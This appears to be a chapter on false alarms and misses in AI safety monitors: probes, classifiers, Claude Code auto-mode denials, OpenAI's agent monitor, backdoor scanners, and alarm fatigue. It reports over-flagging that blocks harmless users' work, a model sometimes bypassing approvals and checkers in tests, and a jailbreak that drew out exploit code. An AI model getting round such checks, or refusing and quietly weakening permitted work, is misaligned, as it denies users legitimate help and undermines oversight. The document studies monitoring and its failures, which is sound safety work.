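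A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one stray high score could cut off a harmless answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore train the probe on averages over 16 tokens and penalise it heavily when it is confidently wrong about a harmless conversation. In the final verdict on an escalated conversation, the probe's score counts for 55% and the larger classifier's for 45%. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

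In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now uses on its Gemini models. False alarms are hard to avoid in this area because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

To choose a threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests 10 times as heavily as misses and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights apply to error rates, so they already account for the rarity of attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count about as much as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests.

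The hardest cases were very long requests, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which an attack might take up only a few lines.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, ordinary long requests | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole text | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
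| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text as a judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probe that averages scores over the whole text missed nearly all short attacks, because the rest of the text dilutes their scores. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms, since a harmless text of a million tokens almost always contains a few with high scores. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Its rates of missed attacks and false alarms on long requests were reasonable, even though it was trained only on short ones. It still missed 42% of the attacks in a set where another model had disguised the request.

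The researchers also combined the probe with a language model. The combined monitor accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, cannot trigger a refusal without the larger classifier's score. Letting the probe flag cases by itself saves computation but leaves its most confident false alarms uncorrected. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

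### Why alert counts don't give a miss rate

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents that its employees use. SecurityBrief reports that in five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

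Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 therefore led to a moderate alert. As with any flag rate, the number of incidents the monitor missed is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of the 1,000 alerts were real incidents.

| If the monitor's miss rate is | Real incidents in total | Incidents that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 444 | 44 |
| 50% | 800 | 400 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 3,600 |

OpenAI would have seen the same 1,000 alerts in every row.

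The absence of top-level alerts has the same limitation. If there were 20 million trajectories, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below about one in 7 million. But if the monitor detected only a tenth of serious cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious cases would be about one in 670,000. If it detected none, the absence of alerts would set no upper limit.

OpenAI has some independent evidence about misses, because the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported. If there had been 30 such reports, for example, that would imply a miss rate of at most about 10% for incidents of that kind. But employees only report incidents they notice, and those are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. Tests with planted incidents avoid that problem, since the testers know how many they planted, but planted incidents may not resemble real ones.

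OpenAI could also have people review a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor passed. If the monitor had missed 400 incidents among 20 million trajectories, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing the trajectories that scored just below the threshold would take less work, but it would find only the incidents that the monitor had nearly flagged.

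## What happens to a flagged system that proves harmless

The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on the response to the flag. A coding agent that receives a refusal can try another command within seconds, but if a government withdraws a company's model, the company can lose all of that model's users for weeks. Under the cost rule, a milder response justifies flagging at a lower probability of harm, so the choice of response also affects how many false alarms a verifier should raise.

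| Response to a flag | What a harmless user loses | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode denies an action | Usually one retry | The agent finds another way, or the user decides |
| Claude Fable 5 passes a request to another model | Some quality in the answer | In some fields, joining a programme for verified users |
| OpenAI's monitoring stops a conversation | The rest of the conversation | No general way to resume |
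| A government orders a model's withdrawal | All use of the model | The government lifts the order |

### A denial and another try

When the checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent then continues, but after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops it and hands over to the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead.

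Isolated false alarms should almost never reach these limits. If errors are independent, a harmless agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 denials at auto mode's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The chance of false alarms on all of a given three consecutive actions would be about one in 16 million.

But false alarms cluster on difficult tasks. On the deliberately unclear requests used by Ji and colleagues, the checker blocked 32% of the harmless actions it judged. At that rate, it would block three given harmless actions in a row about 3% of the time, and the agent would reach 20 denials after about 63 checked actions. Such a job, if unattended, could end half finished even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

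Retries also give a harmful agent more chances. With a 17% miss rate and independent attempts, an agent that kept proposing harmful versions of the same step would get one past the checker 43% of the time before a third denial stopped it. The real figure is probably lower, because the checker is likely to judge similar commands alike. The limit on denials is meant to stop this kind of persistence, but it doesn't always work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in tests a later model, Mythos 5.1, could still sometimes bypass approvals and auto mode's checkers.

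For one kind of flag, auto mode only adds a warning. When an agent delegates a task to a second agent, the checker reviews the second agent's actions before its results come back. If the checker flags those actions, the first agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top. A false alarm does very little harm, but a correct flag prevents harm only if the first agent acts on the warning.

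### An answer from a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this was far better for users than a refusal.

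Answering flagged requests with a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers the best threshold for flagging. Suppose a miss costs $10,000, refusing a harmless user costs $1, and giving that user a weaker answer costs 10 cents. Flagging is then worthwhile above a probability of harm of about 1 in 10,000 if the system refuses, or about 1 in 100,000 if it uses the weaker model. This assumes that the weaker model can't do the harm itself. If it can, flagging gives harmless users worse answers without preventing the harm.

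Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged requests that were probably harmless, and called these requests a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. A user who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

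In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. Some of those flags were correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower. But the average doesn't reflect how often biologists and chemists were affected, because most requests in their fields fell back. If 1% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, they would add only one percentage point to the overall figure.

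*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a somewhat higher rate in independent tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in an index of economically useful work. Most of those were presumably false alarms. Developers using the model's programming interface fared worse, because a flag there produced a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback.

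Refusals can cancel out a stronger model's advantage. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1% overall, against 26.9% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released later and now uses to answer flagged biology requests. The scores don't show how much of the gap the safeguards caused.

Even people who admired the model complained about its safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

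### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic treated a fourth subject, cutting-edge AI development, differently. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, stated that the model would give weaker answers to requests on this subject, such as how to build the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

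Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the underhand loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it helped those who argue that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

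The low rate did little to calm critics, probably because a hidden false alarm can do much more harm than a visible one. Users who see a notice can reword the request or switch to another model, but without one they may trust an answer that the safeguards have weakened and spend days building on it. Hidden false alarms also produce few complaints, which are one of the easiest ways for a developer to learn that a classifier is wrong. Outside testers would have had trouble too, since they could not have distinguished a weakened answer from a real limit of the model.

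Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". But on 10 June, the day after the launch, it said it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. A visible classifier may need to flag more borderline requests than a hidden one, because a determined user who is notified of each flag can try different wordings until one gets through.

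Making the limits visible didn't satisfy everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, writing in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still free to use its best model for its own AI research. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading laboratory give up that use and everyone else keep it. If Howard is right about who should have access, every flag on an honest AI researcher is a false alarm, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't help.

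### A stopped conversation

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can stop a conversation between a developer's program and an OpenAI model. OpenAI offers no general way to resume the conversation and tells developers not to retry the work automatically. The developer should instead halt further actions, keep the records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. That person then compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

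Stopping the conversation doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, so a false alarm can cause damage. If the monitor wrongly stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records will be in the new database and the rest in the old one, and someone will have to finish the move or undo it. In auto mode, the agent could have continued with the rest of the job after a denial.

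The developer may also have little information about what went wrong. An alert gives at most a general category as the reason, and sometimes gives no reason, for instance when the customer uses OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option. If an alert marks the request as paused, the developer knows only that OpenAI registered a block, and the agent may not have stopped. Developers need good records of their own to show that the alarm was false.

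The service can stop a conversation this way only if it can link a new request to the earlier ones. This requires the developer to use certain features, such as OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. Without those features, the service can send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. It doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface at all. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of a wrongful stop by connecting in a different way, but this also removes the protection against a harmful agent.

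### A withdrawn model

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

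The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way.

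Anthropic considered the finding minor from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the vulnerabilities in the demonstration the company reviewed as few, simple and already known. Later tests supported this view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

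Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They acknowledged that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it (Fortune, 2026).

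The government gave a different public explanation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That doesn't amount to agreeing that the finding was minor.

The withdrawal was a false alarm if the government was trying to detect dangerous new abilities and Anthropic and the outside experts were right. If the government was looking for any bypass at all, the alarm was correct, because the Amazon researchers had found a real one. But testing for any bypass wouldn't help a government decide which models to withdraw if, as Anthropic argued, every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

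Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to obtain. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things.

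The settlement led to more false alarms, though less serious ones. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted such a tradeoff in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, where she said nobody could stop the technique without making the models worse at finding bugs.

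This may have added little protection. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help from the weaker model.

### Fewer false alarms, or a narrower rule

Anthropic reduced its false alarms over the following months, starting with biology, where it had blocked almost every question at launch. Some users had reported that harmless requests stopped their sessions mid-task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

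Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original decision. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier. Harmless and dangerous biology can also look very similar. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

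To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, which in August left the model unsuitable for professional biology research.

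The 85% figure doesn't measure how many misses the change added. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones. An 85% cut leaves 150 flags. Those could be all 100 dangerous requests plus 50 false alarms, or only 50 dangerous requests plus 100 false alarms, which would mean 50 new misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate.

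Fable 5.1, the next version, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous Fable 5 safeguards. Part of the expected drop comes from a rule change that lets anyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Flagging a request to find vulnerabilities used to be correct under Anthropic's policy but would now be a false alarm. The 60% figure may also overstate the improvement if "previous safeguards" includes the stricter classifier from June.

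The new rule is also relevant to the dispute over the withdrawal. The government had acted on a report that Fable 5 could be made to find vulnerabilities, and a few months later Anthropic offered that ability to all its users. The rule would still prohibit the exploit code in the report.

### Clearing the person

A developer can also reduce false alarms by finding out who is asking. Suppose one virology request in 10,000 from the general public is malicious, but only one in a million from scientists whose identity and work someone has checked. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the developer should flag the public's requests and pass the scientists', even when the wording is identical. The check changes the base rate, so this works without a better classifier.

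Anthropic runs two programmes of this kind. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to certain models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add its Mythos models to the program. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 for biological research and development, with all other safeguards still in place.

Approval has been slow and selective. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. In August it was still promising to create an access route. With Fable 5.1, it announced the first participants in its life-sciences programme, enrolled in partnership with the US government. At that point only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A biologist elsewhere with an equally harmless question would still get the weaker model's answer. Verification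 also leaves some risk, because an approved person could misuse their access or lose control of their account.

Appeals against individual verdicts are less developed. In auto mode, the user can step in after repeated denials. OpenAI's instructions for stopped conversations cover how to investigate but include no appeal that would restart the work. Anthropic invites feedback on its biology safeguards, but while this feedback may improve the classifier later, it doesn't settle the user's case. Anthropic has a more formal channel for misses, a programme on the reporting site HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

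Reviewing a disputed flag requires a record of what happened, and keeping one can conflict with privacy. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to help it identify false positives, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers. For businesses, it plans to replace this with a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer's staff do any human review by default. Those staff know what their colleagues were working on, so they may recognise a false alarm more easily than Anthropic could, but they may also be more inclined to excuse behaviour that was correctly flagged.

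### Flagged models in a public repository

When a scanner flags a model in a public repository, the host can quarantine it, blocking downloads until someone has investigated, or leave it available with a warning label. In the earlier example of a million models, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 harmless models and 88 dangerous ones.

Quarantine works only if reviews are quick. With ten experts each reviewing one model per working day, the rate given earlier, the average harmless model would wait more than two years. For most makers, that would be little different from a permanent ban. To keep the queue short, the host could quarantine only new uploads or popular models.

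A label avoids the wait but still drives users away. If the labeled models are equally popular and the label deters the same share of downloads from each, it prevents about 114 downloads of harmless models for every download it prevents of a backdoored one. Users can often switch to a similar model, but the makers of the harmless models lose users and reputation.

The label "suspicious" gives a model's maker nothing specific to dispute, and in Tanveer's test every clean model received it. If the label instead includes the phrase the scanner found and explains how that phrase changes the model's answers, the maker can trace the phrase to its source. Weight analysis usually can't supply this detail.

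Even a good explanation resolves only that one piece of evidence against the model. No feasible inspection can rule out every backdoor, so a host that required proof that a model is harmless would never release any from quarantine.

### Repair without proof of tampering

The maker can instead remove the weakness that set off the scanner, whether or not anyone planted it. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this for image classifiers when the trigger changes the whole picture, as a colour filter does, rather than a small patch.

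Natural trojans of this kind can be severe. In one ordinary, untampered model, a change of colour tone made the model mistake 96% of the test pictures of a type of fish for a bird. Tao and colleagues measure such weaknesses by "class distance", which is how much the pictures in one class have to change before the model assigns most of them to another. A short distance makes a model easy to fool, and also makes a clean model look backdoored. DECK lengthens the distance in four steps:

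1. An existing neural network converts clean pictures into abstract features, such as textures and colours.
2. DECK searches for a small change to those features that makes the model misclassify the pictures.
3. A second network turns the altered features back into pictures.
4. DECK retrains the model to classify the altered pictures correctly.

The test of false alarms used models from the fourth round of the TrojAI competition. The organisers had trained the clean models to resist altered inputs, but the top team's scanner still flagged 14 of them. After Tao's team applied DECK to those 14, the scanner flagged none of them, and it detected as many backdoored models as before. The repaired models lost 0.10% accuracy on average.

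Tao's team knew in advance that these 14 models were harmless. A repository host would not know that about a flagged model, but DECK also weakens planted backdoors. Across six kinds of attack, it cut the share of triggered pictures that fooled the model from 99.06% to 1.94%. It repaired all 34 TrojAI models with planted colour-filter triggers, while the best other method repaired 28. A host could therefore apply DECK to every flagged image classifier without first working out which ones somebody had sabotaged.

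That would be much faster than expert review. Treating a small classifier took about 22 minutes on average, so one machine could process 10,000 of them in about five months. However, DECK needs some clean images like those the model was trained on, which the maker has but the host may not. The results also cover only image classifiers, not the language models in the repository example.

Retraining every flagged model could also hide evidence. A sabotaged model might pass the next scan while its backdoor still worked occasionally, and retraining would alter traces that could help investigators find out who planted it. To preserve those traces, the host would have to keep a copy of the model from before retraining.

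Tao and colleagues would prefer makers to harden their models before publishing them. Clean models would then have long class distances, so a planted backdoor should stand out. They also tested an attack designed to account for DECK when planting the backdoor. The trigger worked on 60% of pictures before treatment and 10% afterwards. The attack also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy to 84%, compared with about 92% for a clean model. That drop might make a user suspicious.

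## How frequent false alarms change what reviewers catch

False alarms can cause misses when a person decides what to do about each flag. If nearly every flag so far has been a false alarm, the reviewer learns to dismiss flags quickly and eventually dismisses a correct one. This is called alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect. If a detector flags a share *d* of harmful cases and reviewers recognise a share *r* of those, together they catch a share *d* × *r* of harmful cases. Lowering the detector's threshold raises *d*, but it also sends reviewers more false alarms, which may lower *r*. This drop in *r* can happen even when there are enough reviewers to open every flag.

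*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command that no rule allows. These prompts work like flags from a very crude verifier, and nearly all are for harmless commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the prompts.

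To find out whether users would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's checker.

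| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

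Auto mode alone still lets 11% of the commands through, as Willison points out, but adding human approval would have helped very little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue explains only a small part of their poor results. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or cared little about what happened in a test environment.

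### What the figures leave open

The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users. Knowing they were in an evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the people who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

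Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, a 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session would mean that they were hardly distinguishing between the two.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for its checker to catch. On the deliberately unclear requests described earlier, the same checker let through 70% of the harmful actions it judged. The study doesn't show how people would have done on those requests.

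Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users are careless, since approving a harmless command is correct. Anthropic contrasts this rate with Claude's proposed plans for tasks, 39% of which users reject. This suggests that users read plans, but they can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

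Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For commands covered by these settings, *r* is zero.

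### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a similar problem by asking people to search pictures for a target and varying how often the target is present. For someone reviewing flags, the equivalent frequency is the detector's precision.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a steeper fall in detection in a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

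This is the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Demanding more evidence is partly reasonable, since the cost rule also requires stronger evidence when harm is rarer. It becomes a problem when people give too little weight to the consequences of a miss.

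The shift toward answering "absent" was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit. A coding agent's user gets similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing bad happens. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

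Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to search for a tool among other objects. They let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer, which removed most of the effect.

| Pictures containing a tool | Misses without the key | Misses with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the tool but had already answered "absent" out of habit. If the same happens with permission prompts, a short delay between approval and execution might give reviewers time to reverse a mistaken approval.

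Later work has been less encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as "particularly stubborn". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. Letting people undo an answer can't help if they never saw the target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

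Some studies of radiologists found no effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite one from 2003 and suggest that radiologists avoid hasty answers because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while people in the tool experiment took less than three seconds per picture. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists examined 30 chest images, 15 of them abnormal. Telling them to expect different numbers of abnormal images did not significantly change their accuracy.

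That second result is weaker than it looks. The lowest number the researchers gave was 9 in 30, so no radiologist expected abnormalities to be rare. The analysis also used ROC curves, which can fail to show a change in threshold. Other experiments have found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

### Alarms in hospitals

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or other measurement leaves a set range. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 32 studies, in which the share of alarms that needed attention or treatment ranged from under 1% to 36%.

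Only two of those studies tested whether nurses respond more slowly when exposed to more alarms. At a children's hospital, response times rose with the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, but the researchers found no link between false alarms and response time. Nurses may also respond slowly during a burst of alarms because they are busy, even if they still trust the monitors.

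In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. They estimated that 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the typical response time for a high-severity alarm, but about 21 seconds for a low-severity one. The two kinds make different sounds, so staff can delay responding to low-severity alarms without neglecting high-severity ones. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false, so their results are about alarm volume, not precision.

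Reducing alarms can also cause misses. The 2016 review describes a randomised trial in which staff lowered the oxygen alarm threshold from 90% to 85%. Alarms fell by 61%, but true low oxygen lasting more than a minute was more common (6% against 2%). If staff paid more attention to the remaining alarms, it did not make up for the lost warnings.

### Warnings in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive automatic warnings when an aircraft is too low or too close to another. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter from the US board that investigates transport accidents, describes several cases where these warnings worked but controllers did not act on them.

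In December 2002, a Philippine Airlines jet approached Guam too low. A warning flashed on a controller's screen for 75 seconds, and an alarm sounded for the first five. The controller heard it but contacted nobody. A separate warning system on board alerted the pilots. The jet struck power lines on Nimitz Hill but cleared the houses and ground there by about 30 feet. The controller told investigators that such alerts "go off all the time", but had also wrongly expected a second alarm if the danger continued.

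Korean Air flight 801 had crashed into the same hill in 1997, killing 228 people. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists among the contributing factors that the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately inhibited the low-altitude warning system at Guam. Five years after that crash, the system did warn controllers about the Philippine Airlines jet, but the warning made no difference to the flight.

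When accident investigators asked air traffic controllers why they had missed warnings, the controllers repeatedly blamed the number of nuisance alarms. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of collision alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at centres handling aircraft between airports. However, the controllers' explanations may be biased because they were accounting for their own failures, and looking only at accidents leaves out the alerts that controllers acted on in time.

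*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 collision alerts, 47% of them false, from ordinary air traffic at five facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and the paper concludes that "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent." Controllers often acted before the alert because they had already seen the danger on radar. About half of the alerts were also real, a much higher precision than a monitor for rare harm usually achieves.

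Simulator experiments have produced mixed results on whether frequent false alarms make people less likely to follow warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots followed a collision alert less often as it became more prone to false alarms, but paying less attention to the alert improved their flying. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites similar findings for drivers, but also cites studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often regardless of the false-alarm rate.

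The people who coped best with false alarms could often see the danger for themselves or had plenty of time for each case. A user approving a long series of an agent's commands may be unable to see the danger and have little time to check each command.

### When a more sensitive detector catches less

A simple model shows how a more sensitive detector can reduce the number of harmful cases that reviewers catch. Suppose a detector raises *T* correct flags and *F* false ones, so its precision is *q* = *T*/(*T* + *F*). Let the share of correct flags that reviewers recognise be

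*r* = *q*/(*q* + κ),

where κ is the precision at which they recognise half. Well above κ they recognise nearly all correct flags, and well below it almost none. The number of harmful cases they catch is then

*T* × *r* = *T*²/(*T* + κ(*T* + *F*)).

Setting κ to 0.4% roughly matches the visual-search results. It gives a detection rate of 71% when 1% of cases are real, close to the 70% in Wolfe's experiment, and 27% when 0.15% are real, as in the game.

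The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. It uses the bell-curve model for the detector and assumes there are enough reviewers to open every flag.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | Precision | Share of those that reviewers recognise | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 34 | 3.3% | 89% | 30 |
| 0.004% | 47 | 1.1% | 74% | 35 |
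| 0.01% | 56 | 0.6% | 58% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 78 | 0.08% | 16% | 13 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 0.02% | 4% | 4 |

Reviewers catch the largest number of harmful actions when the false-alarm rate is about 0.004%. Raising the rate to 0.5% nearly doubles the number of harmful actions flagged, but reviewers catch only about a ninth as many as they do at 0.004%.

To find the peak for any detector, suppose that a slightly lower threshold adds Δ*T* correct flags and Δ*F* false ones. The number caught stops rising when its numerator and denominator grow by the same proportion:

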